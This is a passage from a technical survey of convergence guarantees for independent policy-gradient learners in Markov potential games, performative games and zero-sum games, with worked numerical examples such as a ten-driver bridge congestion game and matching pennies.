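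Now solve for |∇F|² and average over T steps. The gains add up to at most D, the furthest F can rise from its starting value. If the bias never exceeds b in size, the result is

average |∇F|² ≤ 2D/(sT) + b² + L·s·v

The table uses D = 1, L = 1, a variance of 100 and a bias of 0.1.

| Step size | Steps | 2D/(sT) | Noise term | Squared bias | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 2.01 |
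| 0.001 | 20,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.0001 | 2 million | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.00001 | 200 million | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.012 |

Smaller steps keep reducing the other two terms, but the bound never falls below 0.01. Ajalloeian and Stich show that this floor is real. For example, if F is −x²/2, its true gradient is −x. A learner whose estimates average 0.1 − x settles at x = 0.1, where the true gradient has size 0.1, instead of at the peak, x = 0.

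A floor for the gradient does not always limit how much the learner loses. In another of their examples, F falls by 1 for every unit of distance from its peak, and the estimates have a bias of 2 pointing away from the peak, so the learner moves away from it forever. A policy cannot move away forever, because its probabilities stay between 0 and 1, but it could end up at the wrong edge.

Bias does less harm if it shrinks along with the gradient. If it is never more than half the length of the true gradient, the learner still reaches a point where the gradient is zero. Bias of this size raises the bound on the number of steps by a third without noise, and by about 78% if noise dominates. But in the x-times-y game, the estimate without the peer-learning term was +0.5 and the true gradient was −0.25, so the bias was three times the size of the true gradient.

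Reducing bias can increase noise. Forced exploration at rate ε keeps the variance of REINFORCE at most proportional to 1/ε, but *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) shows that it adds a bias at most proportional to ε. Under the bound above, with the best choice of ε and s, the typical gradient shrinks as T^(−1/5), compared with T^(−1/4) for unbiased estimates with a fixed variance. Halving the gradient therefore takes 32 times as many steps instead of 16.

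The derivation doesn't cover steps that take a policy outside the allowed range, for instance to a probability of 1.2, after which the player has to move to the nearest allowed policy. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021) handles this case with a different proof and gets an error bound of the same form, in which one term shrinks as the number of steps grows and the other shrinks as the step size is reduced.

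### From a small gradient to an approximate equilibrium

A small gradient usually means only that small changes to a learner's policy would barely help. A very different policy might still do better. In Markov games, a property called gradient dominance rules out this possibility for a single player, provided that the others' policies stay fixed and the players visit every state often enough.

Suppose a player considers switching from policy π to policy π′. In state s, let G(s) be what it would gain by using π′ for one move and then returning to π. The true gain from switching for good is

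V(π′) − V(π) = Σ d′(s)·G(s) / (1 − γ)

where d′(s) measures how often the new policy visits s. The gradient predicts almost the same sum, but weights each state by d(s), how often the old policy visits it. If the player takes its best action in every state, no G(s) is negative, so changing the weights can raise the sum by at most the largest ratio d′(s)/d(s). The best possible gain is therefore at most that ratio times the best gain the gradient predicts. Researchers call the largest such ratio over all policies the distribution mismatch coefficient.

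Suppose a player starts at a door. If it goes left it earns 0.5, and if it goes right it enters a room with two levers, one paying 1 and the other 0. It currently goes right 1% of the time and always pulls the bad lever, so it earns 0.495 on average. The gradient predicts a gain of 0.005 from always going left and 0.01 from pulling the good lever, for a total of 0.015. The best possible gain is 0.505, from always going right and pulling the good lever. That policy visits the room in every episode instead of 1% of them, so the ratio is 100. The bound is therefore 100 × 0.015 = 1.5, which is correct but loose.

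If the player never went right, its gradient would be zero and the player would stay at 0.5 permanently. The theorems therefore assume that every state has some chance of being reached whatever the players do, for instance because episodes can start in any state. Exploring 10% of the time would also help here, since the player would enter the room in at least 5% of episodes and the ratio would be at most 20.

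Under this assumption, *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves that a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no player's gradient points towards a better allowed policy. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* gives a version for approximate equilibria in games with a potential, where all players climb one function. If that function rises at a rate of at most g in every allowed direction, no player can gain more than

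√S · C · g / (1 − γ)

where S is the number of states and C the mismatch coefficient. With 100 states, a coefficient of 10 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 1,000. To guarantee that nobody can gain more than 0.01, the rate has to fall to 0.00001. A lasting bias of 0.001 in the gradient would leave a guarantee of only about 1, when values range from −10 to 10.

Gradient dominance holds for one player at a time, so it leads to a Nash equilibrium but not necessarily to a good one. In the Climb Game from the previous section, the players are at an equilibrium when both choose B and get 7, although both would get 11 if they switched to A together.

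### Why the players have to climb the same function

The analysis above applies to one learner doing gradient ascent on one function. It extends to several players if the game has a potential, which is a single function that, whenever one player changes its policy, changes by exactly as much as that player's value. In the radio game, if the two devices transmit with probabilities x and y, their payoffs are x(1 − 2y) and y(1 − 2x), and x + y − 2xy is a potential. Its derivative in x, 1 − 2y, is the first device's gradient, and its derivative in y, 1 − 2x, is the second device's.

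If each device follows its own gradient, the two together take one gradient step on the potential, even if neither knows that it exists. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* shows that the potential of a Markov game is smooth with

L = 2nγA / (1 − γ)³

for n players with at most A actions each. Two players with two actions and γ = 0.9 have L = 7,200, so the step size can be at most 1/7,200.

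Without a common function, the derivation fails because the gains no longer have to add up to at most D. A player's value also changes when the others move, and their moves can cancel its gains indefinitely. In the x-times-y game, suppose both players start at 1 and take exact gradient steps of 0.1. Player i's step to 1.1 would raise its payoff from 1 to 1.1, but player j's step to 0.9 brings it down to 0.99. Even with no bias or noise in the estimates, the players circle the equilibrium and drift away from it.

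Mazumdar and colleagues test whether a game has a potential by checking whether the effect of player j's parameters on player i's gradient equals the effect of player i's parameters on player j's gradient. The radio game passes because both effects are −2, while the x-times-y game has effects of +1 and −1 and fails. Games that fail can behave in complicated ways. For instance, three players following their gradients can produce the Lorenz system, a classic example of chaos.

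In games outside the Markov setting, gradient learners can even settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 chooses x to minimize the loss x² + 3xy, and player 2 chooses y to minimize −y²/2 − xy. If both take small gradient descent steps, they converge to x = y = 0. There, player 2 could lower its loss by moving in either direction, but it stays put because its gradient is zero. Gradient dominance rules this out in Markov games where each policy is a table of action probabilities, so the danger there is that the players never settle.

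Some games have only an approximate potential. *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games* (Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry, 2024) studies functions that, when one player changes policy, change by the same amount as that player's value, to within κ per unit of policy change. Suppose the second radio device loses 1.2 in a collision instead of 1. Its true gradient becomes 1 − 2.2x, so the slope of the old potential is off by up to 0.2, which acts like a bias. The paper analyses players who see only the state and their own rewards, and who update their value estimates much faster than their policies. Their policies end up where the function is at least as high as its lowest value among the approximate equilibria. The tolerance for these equilibria grows with κ.

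This result covers every finite Markov game in principle, because even a constant function qualifies if κ is large enough. But with rewards of size at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the κ that Maheshwari and colleagues derive for a constant function is 100, while no player can gain more than 20. The result is therefore useful only for games that are close to having a potential.

Convergence can also survive gradient error in zero-sum games, because one player tries to raise the function that the other tries to lower. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) proves convergence to approximate equilibria for two players who each have only an inexact estimate of their own gradient.

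### Converging from nearby

Giannou and colleagues drop the requirement of a special game and ask what happens when the players start close to a particular equilibrium. All of them run policy gradient at once, with a step size proportional to 1/nᵖ in episode n, where p is more than 1/2 and at most 1. Suppose the bias shrinks as n^(−β) and the typical size of the noise grows no faster than n^σ. The two conditions for convergence are

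p + β > 1 and p − σ > 1/2

The first condition makes the sum of step size times bias finite, so bias can push the policies only a limited distance in total. The second condition makes the sum of the squared noisy pushes finite.

For a player using REINFORCE and exploring at rate n^(−r), β is r and σ is r/2, because the variance is proportional to one over the exploration rate. The conditions then require 1 − p < r < 2p − 1, which is possible only if p is above 2/3. With p = 0.8, r has to lie between 0.2 and 0.6. If r is too small, random moves distort the estimates for too long, and if it is too large, the noise grows too quickly.

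The equilibrium also has to be stable, meaning that from every nearby joint policy the players' combined gradient points at least partly towards it. If the players start close enough and take small enough steps, they converge to it with a probability as close to 1 as desired. Games G and H don't meet this condition because the combined gradient around their equilibria is exactly perpendicular to the direction of the equilibrium, so it neither attracts the players nor repels them.

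Giannou and colleagues give a convergence rate for second-order stationary equilibria, where the pull towards the equilibrium grows at least in proportion to the distance from it. With p = 1, a large enough constant in the step size and exploration shrinking as 1/√n, the expected squared distance to the equilibrium after n episodes is of order 1/√n. Unbiased gradients with bounded variance would give 1/n. The gap between the two rates is about the same as in strongly monotone games.

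It is unclear how much this rate adds in practice. Giannou and colleagues say it is not easy to construct a second-order stationary equilibrium that isn't also strict, and they have a stronger result for strict ones. At a strict equilibrium, each player uses one action in each state and would do worse by changing policy alone. For example, one radio device always transmits while the other stays silent.

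The gradient toward a strict equilibrium does not shrink to zero as the players approach it, so a simple change to the update, called lazy projection, lets them reach it exactly in a finite number of episodes. Ordinary policy gradient moves a policy back into the allowed range after every step. If a player's probability of transmitting is already 1 and a bad estimate pushes it down by 0.5, the player transmits only half the time in the next episode. Under lazy projection, the player keeps a running total of all its steps and, when it has to act, uses the allowed policy nearest that total. If the total has reached 5, the same bad estimate lowers it to 4.5, and the probability stays at 1. The player still explores, but less often over time.

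The bound on the number of episodes needed grows as the product of the number of states and the number of actions, raised to the power 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.8, doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by 32.

None of these guarantees holds from every starting point. A game may have several equilibria or cycles that attract the players, and unlucky noise can always carry them away from the equilibrium they started near. The region where convergence is guaranteed may also be tiny. For exact gradients, *Gradient play in stochastic games* calculates a distance from a strict equilibrium within which players are sure to reach it. With two players, two actions each, ten equally visited states, γ = 0.9 and a loss of 1 from any wrong action, that distance is about 0.0000016. The true region may be much larger than the theorem guarantees.

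### When the environment reacts to the policies

In the games discussed so far, the rewards and transitions stayed fixed while the players learned. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas et al., 2025) studies games in which the players' policies change them, which is called a performative effect. One of its examples is AI assistants that change their users' preferences, which then affect later conversations.

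A one-player example shows what happens when a learner ignores how others adapt to its actions. A shop chooses an advertising level x, and customers grow weary of advertising in proportion to the level z they are used to. The shop earns x − x²/2 − 0.5zx. If it treats z as fixed, it follows the gradient 1 − x − 0.5z. As customers get used to the shop's advertising, z catches up with x, and the shop settles at x = 2/3, where 1 − 1.5x = 0. It earns 0.222 there, but would earn 0.25 at x = 0.5 once customers had adjusted. The learner's gradient has a bias of 0.5x, which would be smaller if customers reacted less.

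The shop's resting point is performatively stable, meaning that its policy is the best one for the environment the policy has created. With several players, Sahitaj and colleagues call the corresponding point a performatively stable equilibrium. No player would gain by deviating from it if the environment stayed as it is. At a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by deviating when the environment's reaction is also taken into account. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that earlier methods for this kind of problem, including those for potential games, aim only for the stable point.

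The missing peer-learning term has the same source when other players react to a player's policy. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) gives opponents who adjust to a learner as one example of an environment that reacts.

Sahitaj and colleagues measure the strength of the reaction by

δ = (ω_r + γ·ω_p·√S / (1 − γ)) / (1 − γ)

where ω_r and ω_p limit how fast rewards and transition probabilities change as the policies change. With four states, γ = 0.9 and both rates at 0.01, δ is 1.9, and about 95% of it comes from the transitions, because a changed transition affects all later rewards. They prove that a performatively stable equilibrium always exists if the game has a potential in every environment the policies can create, and that it is an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error proportional to δ.

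If the players in such a game follow exact gradients, the most any player could gain by deviating, averaged over T rounds, is bounded by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as 1/√T, while the second is proportional to √δ and does not shrink as T grows. The second term arises because the potential shifts every time the policies change, and these shifts add up over the rounds. Like the earlier gradient bound, the proof bounds a squared quantity, so the error grows with the square root of the shift.

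This floor shows how the error scales but gives little indication of its size. For two players with two actions each, two states, a mismatch coefficient of 2 and γ = 0.9, the constant term is about 11 million times √δ. No player can gain more than 10, so the bound is informative only if δ is below about one trillionth.

Natural policy gradient, which multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its advantage, has no such floor. Its error shrinks as 1/√T whatever the size of δ, although the constant is larger if players rarely choose their best actions. This guarantee also assumes exact gradients. For ordinary gradient ascent with sampled data, Sahitaj and colleagues add an error term inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of episodes per update, so halving that term takes eight times as many episodes.

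In the experiments, players estimated gradients from play. Stronger performative effects slowed convergence, and in one game the policies kept moving within a region instead of settling when the environment replaced 15% of the players' actions. Natural policy gradient usually converged faster than gradient ascent.

Mandal tightens the floor for independent gradient ascent in potential games, making it proportional to how strongly the potential reacts to the policies rather than to a square root. Mandal also proves that if a player draws one of its past policies at random for each episode, the gain that the gradient predicts from any change shrinks as 1/√T. This result requires neither a potential nor a limit on how abruptly the environment reacts.

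The actual gain may stay large, however, because gradient dominance fails for such mixtures. Each policy in the mixture creates its own environment, and a change that looks bad in some and good in others can average out to a predicted gain of zero. But the changed policy may visit the relevant states much more often in the environments where it does well. Mandal constructs a case in which the predicted gain is zero while the actual gain stays above a fixed amount for every mixture.

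Some error is unavoidable even for a single player that learns from its own episodes. If policies can change the transition probabilities by up to ε, Mandal proves that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of γε/(1 − γ). The best guarantee Mandal proves for a specific algorithm is of order γε/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the first bound is 0.09 and the second is 9.

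## Do independent learners converge in games with a potential function?

Independent learners can reach approximate Nash equilibria in Markov potential games without seeing one another's actions. In these games, as in the radio game, each player's gradient is its part of the gradient of a single function, the potential Φ, so when each player follows its gradient, together they perform gradient ascent on Φ. If all players receive the same reward, Φ is their common value.

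A game with several states may have no potential overall even if each state has one. Suppose two players earn nothing in the starting state. If their choices match, the game moves to a state that pays player 1, and otherwise to one that pays player 2. No state's payoffs depend on the actions taken there, so each state has a potential, but the game as a whole is matching pennies, which has none.

### Ten drivers and a bridge

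Congestion games, in which players share roads or machines that slow down with use, are the classic example of games with a potential function. Suppose ten drivers choose each morning between a bridge and a ring road. The bridge takes k minutes if k drivers use it, and the ring road always takes 5.5 minutes. Each driver sees only their own travel time.

The potential adds up the bridge times as if the drivers had arrived one by one, 1 + 2 + … + k, plus 5.5 for each driver on the ring road. With six drivers on the bridge it is 21 + 22 = 43, and with five it is 15 + 27.5 = 42.5. A driver who leaves the six for the ring road cuts its own time from 6 to 5.5 minutes, and the potential also falls by 0.5. (These are costs, so the drivers go down the potential instead of up.)

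If driver i takes the bridge with probability xᵢ, the derivative of its expected travel time is

1 + Σ xⱼ − 5.5

where the sum runs over the other nine drivers. The derivative of the expected potential with respect to xᵢ is the same. The table shows what happens if all ten drivers start at 0.6 and follow their exact gradients.

| Round | Bridge probability, step 0.05 | Potential | Bridge probability, step 0.3 | Potential |
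|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 44.20 | 0.600 | 44.20 |
| 1 | 0.555 | 43.89 | 0.330 | 45.05 |
| 2 | 0.530 | 43.79 | 0.789 | 47.51 |
| 3 | 0.517 | 43.76 | 0.009 | 54.61 |
| 4 | 0.509 | 43.75 | 1 | 55 |
| 5 | 0.505 | 43.75 | 0 | 55 |

With the larger step, all the drivers react to the same congestion at once and overshoot. From round 4 on, all ten take the bridge one day and none the next. A step of 0.3 would be harmless for one driver learning alone, because that driver's expected time is linear in their own probability of taking the bridge. When all ten learn, each round multiplies their distance from 0.5 by 1 − 9s, where s is the step size, so the distance shrinks only if s is below 2/9. With a hundred drivers and a ring road of 50.5 minutes, s would have to be below 2/99.

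An even mix is an unstable equilibrium. Any difference between two drivers' probabilities of taking the bridge grows by a factor of 1 + s per round, so with a step size s = 0.05, a difference of 0.01 reaches 0.5 in about 80 rounds. Eventually five drivers always take the bridge and five never do, which lowers the potential to 42.5.

For large crowds, Yardim and colleagues instead keep players' policies from drifting apart by adding a small penalty of size τ to each player's objective. Their analysis assumes monotone payoffs, not a potential. If players receive noisy payoffs for every action, the most a player can gain by switching policies is of order τ⁻²/√T + τ⁻¹/√N + τ after T rounds with N players. Ignoring constants, with a million commuters the sum of the last two terms is smallest at τ ≈ 0.03, which leaves an error of about 0.06 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The first term then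 takes about a billion rounds to fall to 0.03.

### Rates with exact gradients

Most of the results bound the Nash regret, which is the average, over the rounds so far, of the largest gain any player could make by deviating. If the Nash regret is at most ε, the joint policy in at least one round was an ε-Nash equilibrium.

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* and *Gradient play in stochastic games*, both from 2021, proved that independent policy gradient needs on the order of 1/ε² updates when players know their exact gradients. Later methods improved the factors in the bound other than ε.

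The gradient weights each state by how often play visits it, so a state visited 1% as often as another gets a step 1% as large for the same action values. Ding and colleagues remove this weight and have each player step directly along its average action values Q̄ᵢ. Their bound does not explicitly depend on the number of states, but it contains the fourth power of a distribution mismatch coefficient, while the earlier bound contained the square.

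*Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Barakat and He, 2024) focuses on the number of players. In mirror descent, a player maximises its estimated value minus a penalty for moving away from its current policy. Using squared distance as the penalty gives the update of Ding and colleagues. Using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are, gives natural policy gradient, the exponential update from the previous section. With this update, if two actions are equally likely and have values 1 and 0, a step size of 0.1 raises the better action's probability to 0.525.

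The table shows how the number of updates grows in the bounds that Alatur and colleagues compare. All of them are proportional to 1/ε².

| Method | Players (N) | Actions per player (A) | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, 2021 | N | A | Number of states, squared mismatch |
| Ding and colleagues | N | A | Fourth power of mismatch |
| Mirror descent, squared distance | N | A | Mismatch |
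| Natural gradient, Alatur and colleagues | √N | none | Mismatch, a constant set by the starting policy |

If the size of the potential stays fixed, a hundred times as many players makes the last bound grow tenfold and the others a hundredfold. But the potential may also grow with N. In the bridge game, if the slowest possible crossing carries a penalty of 1, the potential varies by about N/8. The natural gradient bound is proportional to the square of the potential's size, so it grows as N^2.5, while the 2021 bound is proportional to the size and grows as N². The natural gradient result also assumes that the points where learning can stall are isolated from one another.

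Alatur and colleagues describe a guarantee for natural gradient that needs only 1/ε updates, but it holds only after an unknown number of updates and requires extra assumptions. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) reports that Fox and colleagues proved that the policies of natural gradient learners converge in the last iterate, but did not give a convergence rate.

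A player that sees only its own payoffs may not know whether its game has a potential. Ding and colleagues prove that the same "optimistic" gradient method, which uses the latest gradient to predict the next, finds approximate equilibria both in two-player zero-sum Markov games and in games where all players share one reward, so players can use it without knowing which kind of game they are in.

### Estimates from a player's own trajectory

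In the sampled versions, players usually keep their policies fixed while they collect data. Etesami gives an episodic algorithm for players who see the shared state, their own actions and their own costs. Each time play visits state s, the player takes an action, receives a sample g of the resulting cost, and forms an estimate for every action a:

estimate(a) = g · ( 1[a was taken] / πᵢ(a | s) − 1 )

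Suppose a driver who chooses the bridge with probability 0.25 takes it on one trip, and the trip costs 0.8. The estimate is 0.8 × (4 − 1) = 2.4 for the bridge and 0.8 × (0 − 1) = −0.8 for the ring road. On average, the bridge estimate equals the cost of taking the bridge minus the driver's average cost. The driver averages these estimates over many trips, limits the result to the range −2 to 2, and takes a natural gradient step that keeps every action's probability above a minimum.

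In a game with states, the sample also has to reflect future costs. If a player uses only its immediate cost, the estimate leaves out the effect of its action on later states. For costs between 0 and 1, this error is at most

L = γδ / (1 − γ)

where δ is the most that one player's action can change the probabilities of the next state. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, L is 0.09. Etesami's theorem allows a fixed bias in the estimates, but the bias leaves a permanent term in the regret bound.

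Players must hold their policies fixed during the same periods, but they may not need to send messages to do so. In Etesami's algorithm, an episode ends when play has visited every state a set number of times. Every player sees the state, so if they agree on that number beforehand, each can count the visits and know when the episode ends.

The analysis also assumes that all players use the same step size. In the bridge game, the drivers' steps can differ, because with exact gradients the potential improves whenever every driver's step is below 2/9. But to find that limit, a driver has to know roughly how many others are learning.

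Sampling slows convergence considerably. Ding and colleagues prove a sample bound of order 1/ε⁵ for games with very large state spaces, in which each player's action values are linear in known features. Etesami reports that Dong and colleagues obtained a total Nash regret of order T^(4/5) from bandit feedback, which also corresponds to 1/ε⁵. Mao and colleagues (2022) studied policy gradient in potential games with a fixed number of steps.

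Etesami's bound shrinks as T^(−1/4) after T episodes. Because later episodes need more samples, the rate is slower when measured in single steps, about T^(−1/6) after T steps of play.

In a second algorithm in the paper, players update the policy for the current state after every step instead of in episodes, using a running average of their estimates. This algorithm's bound shrinks as T^(−2/15). The proof requires that play return to every state regularly, because the stored estimate for a state goes out of date while policies elsewhere change. Maheshwari and colleagues had already shown that such learners converge in potential games, but did not give a rate.

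| Setting | Decaying part of the bound | Extra data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | T^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Samples, Ding and colleagues | T^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| Samples in episodes, Etesami | T^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| One update per step, Etesami | T^(−2/15) | about 181 times |

Most earlier bounds contain a mismatch coefficient, which can grow with the number of states. Etesami avoids it by assuming that no player has much influence on the next state, but this leaves a permanent error of order L(1 + L)/(1 − γ), even if the game has an exact potential. With γ = 0.9, no player can gain more than 10. This expression is then about 1 for δ = 0.01 and about 17 for δ = 0.1, which makes the bound useless in the second case. The result therefore suits games with many players, each of whom barely affects the state.

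### Games that almost have a potential

In a Markov α-potential game, when a single player changes policy, the change in that player's value differs from the change in Φ by at most α. Suppose one of the ten drivers has a truck that takes 5% longer to cross the bridge. The old potential is off by at most 0.5 minutes for that driver. Rescaling travel times so that ten minutes equals 1 gives α = 0.05.

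α does not shrink when the policy change is small, unlike the tolerance that Maheshwari and colleagues use. A player that takes a tiny step might gain 0.001 while the potential gets worse by 0.049. Smaller steps therefore don't solve the problem, because they reduce the gain per update but not the possible error. For this reason, the step size in Etesami's episodic theorem has a minimum proportional to √α.

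The error that remains is of order

√N · A^(1/3) · (1 + L)^(2/3) · α^(1/6) / (1 − γ)

for the episodic algorithm, and of order α^(2/15), with different constants, for the one that updates at every step. The sixth root makes even a small α costly. For two players with two actions each, γ = 0.9 and no influence on the state, α would have to be about 0.00000003 to bring this term down to 1, a tenth of the largest possible gain. With ten drivers, the bound is informative only if α is below about 1/4,000, and the truck's α is 200 times that.

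Etesami gets a better result if the potential is itself the expected discounted sum of a payoff φ(s, a) received at each step. Players can then estimate how their actions affect the potential instead of their own costs. Because their updates increase the potential itself, α enters only in the last step of the proof, which shows that players gain little by deviating when the potential is high. The permanent error from α is α itself, or 0.05 in the truck example.

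But the truck driver observes its own travel time, not the potential. If it uses that time as its sample, its estimates have a bias of up to 0.05, which becomes an error of about 0.4 in Etesami's bound, ignoring constants. The additive α therefore does not remove the error that an imperfect potential causes for players who see only their own payoffs.

Etesami also applies the theory to congestion games in which each road or machine has its own changing condition. Players can learn from their own realised costs, and the regret shrinks as T^(−2/15), apart from an error that depends on how strongly the players' choices affect those conditions. In one application, job owners send work to shared machines and see only their own delays.

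### Players who control separate states

Other games are easier to learn because each player's actions affect only its own state, as in Etesami's *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*. For example, in a group of households with solar panels and batteries, each household's consumption affects only its own battery, but total demand sets the electricity price. The rewards in these games don't need to come from a potential function.

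The method describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the long-run share of time the player spends in each combination of state, action and next state. Suppose a household has a full battery and uses a lot of power on 20% of days, and has a full battery and uses little on 30%. When its battery is full, it uses a lot with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If it earns 0.6 on average on days with a full battery and high use, those days contribute 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 to its overall average reward. That overall average is a sum of such products, so it is linear in the household's own shares while the others' policies stay fixed.

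After each day, the household updates these shares as follows:

1. It divides the day's reward by the current share of the combination of state and action that occurred. A reward of 0.6 in a combination with a share of 0.2 gives 3, and all other combinations get 0.
2. It moves its shares a small step in the direction of these estimates.
3. It replaces the result with the nearest shares that are possible. For example, the battery has to become full as often as it stops being full, and every combination of state and action must keep a minimum share.

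The third step depends on how the battery responds to consumption and weather. The household does not know this, so it keeps a range of plausible values for each transition probability. It narrows these ranges only when the number of visits to some combination of state and action reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which happens 20 times in the first million visits to that combination. Households narrow their ranges at different times and need no signal from one another. An earlier version by Qin and Etesami (2024) used episodes and a signal to mark the end of each.

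Etesami's 1/√T bound on average regret, given earlier, applies only after many steps. With two states, two actions, a minimum share of 0.1 and a worst-case average of four steps to visit both states, that takes about ten billion steps.

For arbitrary rewards, low regret leads to an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, not to a Nash equilibrium. Computing a Nash equilibrium in these games is PPAD-hard, so researchers do not expect an efficient algorithm to exist. Etesami proves that the last iterate converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium under an extra condition called variational stability. This condition requires the game to have a unique equilibrium and the players' combined gradient to point at least partly towards it from every other point. The result gives no convergence rate and doesn't cover the bridge game, which has 252 equilibria in which five drivers are on the bridge.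 Jordan and Kamgarpour study games that have separate states and a potential function, where players see their own states only partially.

### Which equilibrium the players reach

Even with an exact potential and exact gradients, the players may reach a poor equilibrium. With five drivers on the bridge, total travel time is 52.5 minutes. With three, it would be 9 + 38.5 = 47.5 minutes, but a fourth driver could cut their time from 5.5 minutes to 4 by switching to the bridge. Drivers ignore the delay they cause others, and the potential does not include it either.

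Maximizing the potential would not solve this problem. Suppose two firms each choose between an old technical standard, which always pays 3, and a new one, which pays 4 if both firms adopt it and 0 if only one does. Both "old, old" and "new, new" are equilibria, and both firms prefer "new, new". Set the potential at "old, old" to 0. If the first firm switches alone, it loses 3, so the potential falls to −3. If the second firm follows, it gains 1, so the potential rises to −2. The potential is therefore highest at "old, old", the equilibrium that pays both firms less.

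If both firms start by choosing each standard half the time, each expects a payoff of 2 from the new standard and 3 from the old one, so both move towards the old one. If both start with the same probability of choosing the new standard, they reach it only if that probability is more than three-quarters.

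## What does not seeing the opponent's actions cost in zero-sum games?

The guarantees for potential games do not carry over to zero-sum games, because two players with opposed interests have no shared function that both try to increase. They can still reach equilibrium using only their own payoffs, but they converge more slowly than if they saw each other's actions. How much more slowly depends on whether the policies they play must converge or only the average of those policies.

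### Circling in matching pennies

In matching pennies, the row player chooses heads with probability x and the column player with probability y. The row player's expected loss is 1 − x − y + 2xy, so the row player's gradient is 2y − 1 and the column player's is 2x − 1. Suppose both know these gradients exactly and take steps of 0.05, the row player to lower the loss and the column player to raise it. They start at x = 0.7 and y = 0.5, where the exploitability gap is 0.2.

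As in the x-times-y game, the players circle the equilibrium, here at x = y = 0.5, and drift 0.5% further from it each round. They complete a lap after 63 rounds, by which time the gap has grown to 0.27, and it never falls below 0.2 during the lap. But x averages 0.500 over the lap and y averages 0.488, and playing these averages would give a gap of only 0.012.

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that, in every zero-sum matrix game, the gap of the averaged strategies equals the players' total regret divided by the number of rounds. Standard bandit algorithms keep regret to the order of √T without seeing the opponent's actions, so the gap shrinks as T^(−1/2). No method can improve on that rate even when players see each other's actions, so hiding the actions does not slow the average's convergence.

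But the players never play their average strategies, and averaging relies on the payoff being linear in each player's strategy. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that this linearity fails in Markov games, where changing a policy also changes which states come up.

### One slow learner and one fast learner

Daskalakis and colleagues avoid the circling by having one player learn much more slowly than the other. In matching pennies, for example, if the column player learns so fast that it always plays its best reply, it plays heads when x is above 0.5 and tails when x is below. When it plays heads, the row player's gradient is +1, so x falls. When it plays tails, the gradient is −1, so x rises. The row player therefore reaches an even mix and stays within one step of it, while the column player keeps switching between pure heads and pure tails.

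Daskalakis and colleagues' theorem covers zero-sum Markov games in which both players use REINFORCE. For a target error ε, the slow player's step size is of order ε^10.5 and the fast player's is of order ε⁶. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the fast player's steps are about 32,000 times as large. The number of episodes is polynomial in 1/ε, the numbers of states and actions, the typical episode length and a distribution mismatch coefficient. They did not try to make this polynomial small.

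Averaged over the episodes, the slow player's loss against an opponent who fully exploits its policy is guaranteed to be within ε of the best the slow player could achieve. A policy drawn at random from the run is therefore good in expectation, but the last one may not be. The fast player has no such guarantee, as the jumping column player illustrates. To find good policies for both, the players have to run the method a second time with their roles swapped.

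The method needs its prior agreement on who is slow because two players with the same step size may start circling again.

Daskalakis and colleagues asked whether players using equal step sizes could do without the agreement. One candidate is the extragradient method, in which each player takes a trial step, finds the gradient there, and uses it to make the real step from the original point. In the matching pennies example, this moves the players 0.5% closer to equilibrium per round instead of 0.5% further away. The method also converged in their experiments on small stochastic games, but they showed that the usual proof technique fails even with a single state and two actions per player.

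For matrix games, methods of this kind are well understood when players receive exact gradients. With the best of them, the gap of the strategies actually played shrinks as 1/T. Convergence slows when players have to estimate their gradients from one payoff at a time.

### Why playing well hides the payoffs

Fiegel and colleagues proved in 2025 how large that slowdown has to be. Games G and H belong to the family of games in their proof:

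| Row player's chance of losing | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Bottom row | 1/3 | 2/3 |

G has ε = 1/12 and H has ε = −1/12. In every game of the family, the column player should mix evenly. The row player should choose the top row more than half the time if ε is positive and less than half the time if it is negative. If the row player's probability of choosing the top row is on the wrong side of one half, the gap is at least |ε|/2. The row player therefore has to find out the sign of ε.

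Suppose the column player chooses Left with probability 1/2 + δ. The row player's chance of losing is then

top row: 1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε

bottom row: 1/2 − δ/3

The row player can learn δ, the column player's lean, by playing the bottom row. But ε appears only in the product δε, so the row player can learn ε only while δ is nonzero.

The top row's chance of losing differs by δ/3 between G and H, so the row player learns less about its own equilibrium policy as the column player approaches equilibrium. If the column player always chooses Left, the difference is 1/6, and the row player needs about 80 plays of the top row to reduce its typical error to a third of that difference. It needs about 2,000 plays if the column player chooses Left 60% of the time, and about 200,000 at 51%.

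When only the average has to converge, the column player can choose Left for one long stretch and Right for another. Its play still averages to an even mix, and the row player can learn from the strong lean toward one action in each stretch. Under last-iterate convergence, the lean itself has to shrink.

### The limit on the rate

After T rounds, the row player's information about ε is of the order of ε² times the sum of the column player's squared leans so far. The row player can tell ε from −ε only when that product reaches some constant, so the smallest shift it can detect is about one over the square root of the sum. The lean in any round is at most about three times the gap, because the row player can exploit a column player who leans.

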